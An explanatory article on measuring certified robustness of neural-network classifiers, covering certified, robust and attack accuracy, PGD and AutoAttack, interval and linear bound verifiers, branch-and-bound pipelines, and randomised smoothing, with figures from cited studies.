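# Measuring certified robustness: certified accuracy, verified error, latent robustness and the cost of computing them during training

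## Robust accuracy and the two ways to bound it

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It is certifiably robust at a given photograph if a mathematical proof shows that no small change to the pixels alters a correct answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier is right and a proof procedure succeeds. Researchers use it in place of robust accuracy, the share of images on which the classifier stays correct under every small change, because robust accuracy is usually too hard to compute.

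Interest in the subject goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the change to an image that most increased a neural network's prediction error. A hardly perceptible change was enough to make the network misclassify the image, and the same change could also make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that the search could take just one computed step per image. They used this method to alter handwritten digits that people could still read easily, and a network misclassified 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%. An adversarial example is an input like these, which is misclassified despite being close to a correctly classified one.

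### The perturbation set and the margin

Nobody can prove anything about "small changes" without first fixing which changes count. The perturbation set of an input x is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of it, and ε is the radius. Work on certified training nearly always measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value, the L-infinity norm:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{\, x' : \max_j |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

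CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The image file stores each value as a level from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale the levels to run from 0 to 1, so one level is 1/255. At ε = 2/255, a red value of 100 may become anything from 98 to 102. All the other values may also move by up to two levels at the same time, each in its own direction, and a person would see hardly any difference.

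The network gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest. The margin is the score of the true class y minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x', y) = f_y(x') - \max_{i \ne y} f_i(x')$$

Suppose the untouched photograph scores 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and less for everything else. The margin is 1.5 and the prediction is correct. If some image in the perturbation set scores higher for "dog" than for "cat", its margin is negative and it is an adversarial example. The network is robust at this photograph if the smallest margin in the set, written m\*, is above zero.

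Clean accuracy is the share of test examples with a positive margin at the original input, and robust accuracy is the share with m\* > 0. The names vary between papers. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) calls robust accuracy "adversarial accuracy". *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) defines that term the same way, but the figures it reports under it come from attacks, which can only estimate robust accuracy.

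### Why robust accuracy resists direct computation

Measuring clean accuracy takes one run of the network per image. Robust accuracy counts an image only if the network classifies every point in a continuous set around it correctly. Even counting only the points that an image file can store, five possible levels for each of 3,072 numbers give about 10^2147 versions of a single image.

A network's good behaviour at randomly sampled points in the set is weak evidence about the worst point, because the damaging points are rare and lie in particular directions. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of the full permitted size, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial digits.

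m\* can be computed exactly in principle, and in practice for small networks. But *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, points out that the problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known exact algorithm grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. It adds that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the exact radius. The remaining approaches are partial, and either search for a failure or try to prove that none exists.

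### Searching for a failure

An attack looks for an adversarial example inside the perturbation set. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool. It repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

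Here L is the training loss, which grows as the true class's score falls relative to the others, and θ is the network's weights. The attack typically starts from a random point in the set. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any value more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is similar but takes a single step of size ε.

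If the search ends at a point with a negative margin, the network is not robust at that image. Otherwise, the network may be robust there, or the search may have missed such a point. Attack accuracy is the share of examples that the network classifies correctly and on which the attack fails.

A search can miss adversarial examples for many inputs. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Tjeng and colleagues later compared PGD with exact results. For one small network trained on MNIST handwritten digits, PGD put the error at 39.22% for a large radius of 0.4, but the true error was 48.98%, so PGD had missed adversarial examples for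 nearly 10% of the digits. For a network with the same architecture at radius 0.1, the gap was only 0.27 percentage points. PGD missed adversarial examples most often when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the permitted range.

A stronger attack gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, runs four attacks and counts an example as surviving only if all of them fail. The combination helps because two attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. The result is still an upper bound because the search can miss adversarial examples.

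### Searching for a proof

A verifier computes a lower bound on m\* instead of evaluating the network at chosen points. A positive bound proves that the margin is positive everywhere in the set. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the verification method that needs the least computation, passes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, describe what one can ask of a verifier as two implications. A verifier is sound if "proved" implies "robust", so that it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example. It is complete if, in addition, "robust" implies "proved", so that it misses nothing. An incomplete verifier is sound but may return no proof for a robust input. Suppose that the cat's smallest margin is really 0.4 and an incomplete verifier returns a lower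 bound of −0.3. The bound is true and of no use, and it is not evidence that an adversarial example exists. (Li and colleagues also admit verifiers that are sound only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. Randomised smoothing, which classifies by a vote over noisy copies of the input, relies on these.)

Incomplete verifiers can guarantee much less robustness than a network actually has. When Tjeng and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest adversarial example on small MNIST networks, the best incomplete method guaranteed less than half of the true L-infinity distance. Their own complete verifier gave the first exact robust accuracies for MNIST classifiers. But a complete verifier is only guaranteed to reach an answer if it has unlimited time. They stopped theirs after 1,200 seconds per image, and a complete verifier with a time limit leaves some inputs undecided, as an incomplete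 one does.

Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time budget as well as on the network. In the same study, the best earlier method gave one CIFAR-10 network a certified accuracy of 46.41% at ε = 2/255, and the new method gave 49.80% with the same weights.

### The ordering of the four accuracies

Fix one network, one test set and one radius, and consider a single example. If a sound verifier has proved it robust, then it is robust. If it is robust, the original input is classified correctly, since it belongs to its own perturbation set, and every attack that stays within the set must fail. And if an example counts towards attack accuracy, the network classifies the original correctly by definition. Each condition implies the next, so averaging over the test set gives

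**certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.**

The ordering may not hold if the verifier is unsound, if the attack uses perturbations outside the allowed set, or if the accuracies are measured on different networks or test images.

Three networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 show how far apart the two bounds can be. The first is the network that Tjeng and colleagues verified. The other two come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), in which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma trained a "student" network to be easy to certify, guided by a "teacher" of the same architecture that had been trained only against attacks.

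| Network | Clean | Attack | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tjeng and colleagues | 60.86% | 50.16% | 49.80% | 0.36% |
| Student, Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% | 3.18% |
| Teacher, Melis and colleagues | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | up to 72.41% |

The last column is attack accuracy minus certified accuracy, which is the share of examples that no attack has broken and no verifier has proved robust. For the student, 20.79% of the images are misclassified without an attack, attacks break another 10.83%, the verifier proves 65.20% robust, and 3.18% remain undecided. Its robust accuracy is therefore between 65.20% and 68.38%. The teacher's could be almost anything up to 72.41%, so we cannot tell from these figures which of the two is more robust. The teacher's "about 0%" is also a rough estimate. The verifier failed on the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds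 for each, but ten failures in a row are statistically compatible with a certified share of up to about a quarter.

Attack accuracy counts every undecided example as a success, while certified accuracy counts it as a failure. On the first network, most undecided examples were vulnerable. PGD alone left 1.97% of the images undecided, and the complete verifier then found adversarial examples for most of these, or 1.61% of the images. This is only one network, and the balance could differ on others.

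### Training against the worst case

The same two approximations reappear when the aim is to make a network robust in the first place. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the original inputs. Mądry and colleagues replaced this with the average of the worst loss in each perturbation set:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \Big)$$

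The outer minimisation trains the model, and the inner maximisation is the attacker's problem. Solving the inner problem exactly is as impractical during training as it is at test time, and it would have to be repeated at every step because the weights change.

Adversarial training approximates the inner maximum from below. For each training image, it runs an attack such as PGD and updates the weights on the loss at the point the attack found. That loss cannot exceed the worst loss in the perturbation set, so a low value may mean only that the attack has stopped working. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case, catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a one-step attack still resists that attack while its accuracy against PGD drops to about zero. Training with multi-step attacks is less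 prone to this but takes more computation.

Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so if the bound is small, the true worst-case loss is small too. A fast verifier, usually IBP, computes a lower bound on the gap between the true class's score and each rival's, and training evaluates the loss as though all those worst gaps occurred together. This also penalizes the network for combinations of scores that no image in the set produces, which lowers clean accuracy. With one seven-layer architecture on CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 91.27% after ordinary training, 88.67% after PGD training at ε = 2/255 and 67.49% after IBP training at the same radius. The IBP network had a certified accuracy of 55.99%. The verifier certified none of the first ten images for the PGD network.

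Many current methods mix the two. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the attack loss and the IBP loss. SABR first runs an attack, then computes IBP bounds over a small box around the point it found. The resulting loss is in general neither a lower nor an upper bound on the worst case, so Mao and colleagues describe such losses as unsound. The certificates are still sound, because they come from a sound verifier run on the finished network, however it was trained. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned four methods over the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the best trade-offs all came from SABR and MTL-IBP. At 8/255, plain IBP produced some of the best ones, and the methods differed only modestly.

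## How to compute certified accuracy on a test set

An evaluator obtains certified accuracy by counting. With n labelled test examples, a radius ε, and a verifier V that has a time limit T to prove that the prediction cannot change, the formula is

$$\text{certified accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\hat y(x_i) = y_i \ \text{ and } \ V_T(x_i, \varepsilon) = \text{proved}\,\big]$$

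Here ŷ(x_i) is the class the network predicts, y_i is the true class, and the term in the sum is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The denominator is always the full number of examples, including misclassified images, images on which an attack succeeds, and images on which the verifier runs out of time.

Dividing by only the correctly classified images gives a larger number than certified accuracy. The student network of Melis and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 79.21% and a certified accuracy of 65.20% at ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, so the verifier proved 82.3% of its correct predictions robust. This percentage is a legitimate statistic, but it can rise because the network misclassifies more of the difficult images.

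The fraction in the formula has several names. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls it certified robustness, and other papers call it verified robust accuracy. Mao and colleagues also define its complement, certified error, as one minus certified accuracy. Much of the literature calls this complement verified error, but Xu and colleagues use that term for a different quantity, which they measure with an attack on training examples.

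"Certified defence" is an even looser term. According to *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023), it can mean training that minimises a worst-case loss, measuring certified accuracy on a test set, or running a check while the model is in use that withholds any prediction it cannot certify. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates how often the model would be right on new data with an adversary present. It does not certify any particular new input, which would require running the verifier again on that input.

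### Certificates for wrong answers

The formula has two conditions because a verifier can prove that a wrong prediction is stable. Mangal and colleagues define a model as locally robust at x if it assigns every input within ε of x the same class as x, whether or not that class is correct. A network that classifies a photo of a cat as a dog by a wide enough margin is therefore locally robust at that photo. If the verifier instead computes a lower bound on the true class's margin over the other classes, a positive bound proves both conditions, because the perturbation set includes the original image.

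Once a model is in use, a verifier has no labels, so it can only test whether the predicted class is stable. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues studied what such a certificate indicates about correctness. They trained four small networks on ten classes of German traffic signs and varied the radius on 4,800 test images. At each radius, they counted certified correct and certified incorrect predictions separately. Certified accuracy is the number of certified correct predictions divided by the total number of test images.

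In a rounded example from their results, requiring a certificate reduces correct predictions from 90% to 80% of the images and wrong ones from 8% to 2%. The certified accuracy is 80%, but someone who ignored the labels would report 82%. The certificate is informative because requiring it removes about three quarters of the errors and only about a ninth of the correct answers. Still, roughly one certified prediction in forty is wrong. The trade-off is worse for some networks. On the two without convolutional layers, reducing certified errors to about 2% left only around 50% of the images certified and correct.

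This link between stability and correctness weakens when the images change. Franco and colleagues measured the link as the area under a curve, which is in effect the chance that a random correct prediction has a larger certified radius than a random wrong one. If there were no link, the area would be 50%. For a convolutional network trained against PGD, it was 87.7% on the ordinary test images. When they rescaled the images by random factors between 0.1 and 1, it fell to 54.4%, and accuracy fell from 90.8% to 38.6%.

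Inputs from outside the task altogether have no correct class, yet a verifier can certify them too. Franco and colleagues prove a result of this kind for ReLU networks, whose hidden neurons pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now multiply an input by a larger and larger factor. Beyond some point it never leaves its region again, and the class whose score grows fastest pulls steadily away from the others. The verifier will then certify the prediction, provided that the perturbation set also fits inside the region. (The proof needs a mild condition, that no two classes respond identically to the input there.)

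Franco and colleagues acknowledge that real images cannot be moved that far, because their pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Their experiments are better evidence about practice. One traffic-sign network was also trained on unrelated photographs, a technique called outlier exposure that is meant to make a network less confident on foreign inputs. Measured by the same kind of area, a random traffic sign stayed certified to a larger radius than a random CIFAR-10 photograph only 18.9% of the time. For three networks of the same design trained without outlier exposure, the figure was between 55.4% and 60.4%. The result far below chance therefore comes from outlier exposure, but none of the four networks had certificates that separated traffic signs from CIFAR-10 photographs well.

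### How a verifier computes a bound

Most verifiers use convex relaxation. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) describes certification as a process that goes through the network layer by layer and computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. Where the exact set of possible values is too complicated to track, the method replaces it with a simpler set that contains it. Any bound that holds on the larger set also holds on the exact set, so the proof stays valid, but the bound may be weaker than necessary.

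IBP uses the simplest such set, a box, which gives each neuron an interval of its own and ignores every connection between neurons. For a layer that computes Wz + b, write the incoming intervals as a centre μ and a half-width r. The outgoing intervals then have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r$$

where |W| is the weight matrix with all its signs made positive. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP simply applies it to both ends of the interval.

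Mao and colleagues illustrate this with the toy network

$$y = 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad x_1, x_2 \in [-1, 1].$$

Each input has centre 0 and half-width 1. The sum therefore has centre 0 and half-width 2, which is the interval [−2, 2]. The ReLU turns this into [0, 2], and subtracting from 2 gives [0, 2] again. IBP has proved that y is never negative, using only a handful of additions. The bound is exact here, since y really does reach 0 when both inputs are 1. (If y were a classifier's margin, this would just miss a certificate, because a margin of zero is a tie.)

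The result is much worse when the same quantity reaches the output by two routes. Take a margin that depends on a single input:

$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x + 0.5, \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

For positive x, the first two terms cancel and the margin is 0.5. For negative x, the ReLU is zero and the margin is 0.5 − x, which is larger. The true minimum is therefore 0.5, so the prediction is robust. IBP bounds ReLU(x) in [0, 1] and −x in [−1, 1], then adds the two lower bounds and the constant to get 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. This combines a ReLU output of 0, which requires x to be zero or negative, with a −x of −1, which requires x to be 1. No single input meets both conditions, but a box includes the combination because it bounds each term separately.

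A linear bound keeps the connection. Whatever the sign of x, ReLU(x) is at least a·x for any slope a between 0 and 1. Putting this line in place of the ReLU gives

$$m(x) \ \ge\ (a - 1)\,x + 0.5 \ \ge\ a - 0.5 .$$

The bound is −0.5 with a = 0, no better than IBP, and 0.5 with a = 1, which is exact and proves the prediction robust. Any slope a above 0.5 would also certify it.

CROWN, a widely used verification method, does this for a whole network. It works backwards from the margin, replacing each unstable neuron with a line above or below it, until it has a linear function of the pixels, whose minimum over a box is easy to compute. A neuron is unstable if its bounds allow both negative and positive inputs, so that the ReLU may be off or on. Stable neurons are already linear. CROWN sets the slopes of the lines by a fixed rule, while α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the best bound,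 as the toy calculation does when it moves a from 0 to 1. CROWN-IBP saves computation by taking the hidden-layer bounds from IBP and using the backward calculation only for the output.

The other remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x ≤ 0, the ReLU outputs 0 and the margin is 0.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. If x ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs x and the margin is exactly 0.5. The margin is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. The split must be combined with linear bounds, because on the case from 0 to 1, plain IBP pairs the smallest ReLU output with the largest x and still returns −0.5.

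IBP would succeed if one cut the range of x into finer pieces. On a piece of width w, its bound is never worse than 0.5 − w, so a width of 0.25 is enough. This works for one input but not for an image, since halving the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values just once makes 2^3072 boxes. Verifiers for image networks therefore split on unstable neurons. In the branch-and-bound method, the verifier picks an unstable neuron, bounds its "on" and "off" cases separately, closes every case with a positive bound and splits the rest again. With k unstable neurons there can be up to 2^k cases, so the method depends on closing most of them early.

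### The certification pipeline

A robustness proof is equally valid whether its bound took little compute or a lot. Evaluators therefore run verifiers in order of increasing compute and give each one only the images that the earlier ones left undecided.

1. Classify the original image. If the prediction is wrong, the image is not certified.
2. Run an attack. If it finds an adversarial example, the image is not certified.
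3. Compute a cheap bound on the margin. If it is positive, the image is certified.
4. Try tighter and more expensive bounds, ending with a search over cases.
5. If the time limit passes without a proof, the image is not certified.

The attack in step 2 saves hours of trying to verify images for which it has already found an adversarial example, and it also gives the attack accuracy. It does not change the certified accuracy, because no sound verifier could prove those images robust.

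Xu and colleagues took their pipeline from COLT, a training method by Balunović and Vechev. They attacked each correctly classified image with PGD, then tried to certify the images that were still classified correctly, using a relaxation from the DiffAI software. They passed the images that the relaxation could not certify to a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. One such binary variable can represent whether an unstable neuron is off or on.

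Encoding every unstable neuron in this way would make the search exact but usually far too slow. Xu and colleagues first encoded only the last layer as a MILP. If that failed, they spent up to 50 additional binary variables on the ReLUs after the last convolution and used the triangle relaxation for the others. For a neuron with input z between l < 0 and u > 0, this relaxation admits every output y that satisfies

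$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

These three lines enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region containing all the points (z, ReLU(z)) on the interval. The triangle alone would have been enough to verify the toy margin above, since y ≥ z implies that ReLU(x) − x cannot be negative.

Fifty binary variables still allow about 10^15 on-off combinations, although a solver can rule out most of them without checking each one. The cap also makes the procedure incomplete. If a network has more unstable neurons than the cap covers, some of them stay relaxed however long the solver runs, so the procedure may fail to prove that a robust image is robust. Xu and colleagues counted every such image as not certified, and they ran the procedure on all 10,000 test images.

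Current pipelines have the same structure with stronger components. Melis and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a verification library that runs mostly on graphics processors. After checking the clean prediction and running AutoAttack, they tried IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN in turn. They then used branch and bound on the unresolved images, with β-CROWN building the constraint from each split neuron ("on" or "off") directly into the linear bound. They allowed 400 seconds for this stage and 1,000 seconds per image overall. Mao and colleagues ran IBP, then CROWN-IBP, then MN-BaB, which also uses branch and bound but tightens the relaxation by constraining several neurons jointly. They also allowed 1,000 seconds per image.

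They evaluated one CIFAR-10 network, trained with MTL-IBP, on all 10,000 test images at ε = 2/255. The network misclassified 2,118 images without any perturbation, and PGD and the attack built into MN-BaB found adversarial examples for another 1,113. IBP alone certified only 62 images and CROWN-IBP 2,331, while the full procedure with MN-BaB certified 6,441, giving a certified accuracy of 64.41%. More than 4,000 of the certified images needed MN-BaB, the stage that takes the most computation. The remaining 328 images were classified correctly and withstood the attacks, but could not be certified.

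### One network, several certified accuracies

If the evaluators had stopped after IBP, they would have reported a certified accuracy of 0.62% for the same weights, and after CROWN-IBP 23.31%. All three figures are correct lower bounds on robust accuracy. The full comparison by Mao and colleagues shows that the size of the gap depends on how the network was trained. It also includes TAPS, which uses IBP bounds for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, and STAPS, which does the same on a small box around an attacked point.

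| Training method | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

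The table lists the networks from highest to lowest certified accuracy under IBP, and the order is exactly reversed under MN-BaB. Someone who compared training methods using only IBP, which needs less compute, would have picked the network with the lowest certified accuracy under the stronger MN-BaB and dismissed the one with the highest as practically worthless.

Unstable neurons are part of the explanation. Mao and colleagues obtained a lower estimate of their number by sampling perturbed inputs and counting the neurons that switched, and an upper estimate with IBP. The two estimates are close in the IBP-trained network, at 0.97% and 1.26% of all neurons, but further apart in the MTL-IBP network, at 1.53% and 3.42%. IBP training produces weights for which interval bounds are tight. Methods that rely less on those bounds during training gain accuracy, but the resulting networks need a verifier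 that can handle the neurons whose stability IBP cannot determine.

The choice of verifier matters much less among strong verifiers. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier, on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255, both certified 6,436 images and neither certified 3,549, so their results differed on only 15. At ε = 8/255, their results differed on 9. Mao and colleagues see this as a sign that the algorithms have matured, but note that the two verifiers use the same principles, so both may fail on the same images.

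A low certified accuracy may come from a fragile network or a weak verifier, and we cannot tell which from the figure alone.

### What an evaluator has to state

The radius and the norm define the claim and also limit which methods can certify it. IBP suits the L-infinity norm because that perturbation set is already a box. The L2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the set is a ball, which IBP must first enclose in a box. Mao and colleagues observe that at a radius of 1, which is typical in work on randomised smoothing, this box covers the full range of every pixel, so the bounds are meaningless. A perturbation set can also be defined without a norm. Franco and colleagues also certified rotations, shears and changes of scale, for which the evaluator has to give the range of angles or factors.

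Preprocessing can change the radius without anyone noticing. Software usually normalises CIFAR-10 images before the network receives them, by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a radius of 2/255 on the pixel scale becomes 8/255 on the normalised scale. An evaluator who applied 2/255 to the normalised values would test only a quarter of the intended radius.

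Certified accuracy can also depend on whether the perturbation set includes impossible images, such as those with a pixel darker than black. Xu and colleagues exclude these images by limiting pixel values to between 0 and 1. Otherwise, the verifier must cover them too, which can only lower the certified accuracy.

Evaluators should report which test images they used and how they chose them. Xu and colleagues certified the full test set, while Franco and colleagues used 1,000 images for their rotation experiments because each certificate took so long to compute. Using a smaller sample adds sampling error to the certified accuracy.

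The verifier's name needs to be reported with its settings, because the order of the stages, any cap on binary variables and the time limit for each stage all affect the count. The hardware matters too, since a faster processor gets through more cases in 400 seconds. Melis and colleagues certified most of their networks on a slice of an A100 graphics processor but sometimes used a full A100 or H100 for the harder settings. They list their CIFAR-10 student's certified accuracy as 65.20% in one comparison and 65.08% in another, with the same clean accuracy of 79.21%. The difference is twelve images, about what one might expect from a few proofs finishing just before or after the time limit.

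## Certified accuracy under randomised smoothing

The verifiers described so far compute bounds through every layer of a network, which becomes harder as networks grow. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs on noisy copies of an input, so the same proof applies to any architecture. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the version that most later work follows and applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that other certification methods of the time could not handle. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) still describes smoothing as a leading scalable method.

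### The smoothed classifier

The method starts from an ordinary network f, the base classifier, and builds a second classifier g from it. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose after someone adds Gaussian noise to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. At σ = 0.25, a value typically moves by about 64 of the 255 levels, far more than it moves in the perturbations that g can provably resist.

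Let p be the probability that f chooses the top class under this noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that if p is above one half, g returns the same class everywhere within an L2 distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1 at 0.84 and about 2 at 0.977.

The proof considers the worst base classifier that fits the known value of p. An adversary who adds a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The shift does most damage if f chooses the top class on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and another class on the side towards which the cloud moves. The top class then keeps a probability of

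$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma\big),$$

which is above one half exactly when δ is shorter than R. Every other base classifier with the same p does at least as well.

No proof that uses only the class probabilities can certify a larger ball than the formula does. A particular smoothed classifier may still be much more robust than its certificate shows. Cohen and colleagues constructed a smoothed classifier that never changes its prediction, although the formula certifies only an arbitrarily small radius at a chosen input.

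### From votes to a radius

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's probability. The chance that this bound is too high is at most α, usually 0.001.
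4. Abstain if the bound is at most one half. Otherwise, return the candidate and the radius that the formula gives for the bound.

The second step needs fresh copies because the first 100 were used to choose the candidate class, so reusing them would bias the estimate. If the first step picks the wrong class, the bound usually falls below one half and the procedure abstains.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and 99,000 of the 100,000 votes go to "cat". The lower confidence bound is about 0.989 and Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29, or about 0.57. A perturbation of this length could change one colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 146 levels, or all 3,072 values by 2.6 levels each. The certificate therefore also covers every L-infinity change of up to 2/255.

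A unanimous vote does not prove that p is 1. A class with a true probability of 0.99993 would still win all 100,000 votes about once in a thousand runs, so the lower bound can be no higher than that. In general, the bound after n unanimous votes is α^(1/n), which caps the radius at

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n}) \approx 3.8\,\sigma \quad \text{for } n = 100{,}000,\ \alpha = 0.001.$$

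At σ = 0.25, the cap on the certified radius is about 0.95, even for a classifier that assigns the same label to every image. More samples raise the cap slowly. Certifying a radius of 4σ requires about 220,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ requires about 24 million.

With a small sample, the cap can determine the reported result. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 samples per input. For one language model and dataset, the median certified radius was 0.456 at σ = 0.25, 0.913 at σ = 0.5 and 1.826 at σ = 1. All three equal 1.826σ, the cap for 200 samples at α = 0.001. At least half the inputs had therefore reached the cap, and a larger sample could have given them larger radii.

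The formula also makes a pessimistic assumption about the remaining votes, namely that they all go to one rival class. The full theorem uses the rival's probability q as well:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\big)$$

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version can certify an input even when p is below one half. With p = 0.45 and q = 0.20, the radius is 0.36σ, whereas the simpler procedure abstains. Cohen and colleagues kept the simpler version because they found that votes outside the top class tended to go to a single runner-up.

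### What the guarantee covers

A certificate is usually said to "hold with probability 0.999". This probability is over the random noise sampled during certification. For any given image, at most one run in a thousand would return a radius that is too large. The remaining 0.001 is not an attacker's chance of success, because if the confidence bound is correct, the smoothed classifier g keeps its prediction under every perturbation within the radius.

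On a whole test set, the errors can add up. Among 10,000 images, one should expect up to ten false certificates. Cohen and colleagues therefore call the share of correct and certified images "approximate certified accuracy", and they derive a correction. If the procedure certifies a share A of m images, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(A - \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\rho)}{m}} - \frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{3m}\right).$$

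With α and ρ both at 0.001, the correction lowers a measured certified accuracy of 49% to 48.0% on 500 images and to 48.8% on 10,000. Cohen and colleagues considered the difference negligible and left the correction out of their main figures. An evaluator can also choose a smaller α. At α = 10⁻⁷, all 10,000 certificates hold simultaneously with probability at least 0.999, and the radius in the worked example shrinks only from 0.573 to about 0.567.

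These guarantees apply only to g. The base network f may misclassify the original photograph or have adversarial examples very close to it, because the theorem depends only on f's predictions under noise. Certifying g therefore gives no guarantee if f is deployed instead. Likewise, an attack on f gives no upper bound on the robust accuracy of g.

Deploying g means taking a vote on every input. Cohen and colleagues use a faster procedure that returns the leading class if it is clearly ahead of the runner-up and otherwise abstains. With 100 samples, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and abstained on 12% of them. With 10,000 samples, it abstained on 1%. An adversary can cause abstentions by perturbing an input to near the edge of its certified radius. The top class may then have a probability only just above one half, so the vote is close and the procedure often abstains, even though g's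 prediction has not changed.

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), which recertifies a published CIFAR-10 model, does not claim soundness against an adversary who exploits rounding errors.

### Certified accuracy as a curve

Deterministic verifiers usually test one radius at a time. The sampling procedure returns a radius for each image, so a single pass over the test set gives the certified accuracy at every radius r, which is the share of images with the correct class and a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0, it is the clean accuracy of g, with abstentions counted as errors. Cohen and colleagues obtained these values on CIFAR-10, training a 110-layer network separately for each noise level:

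| σ | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
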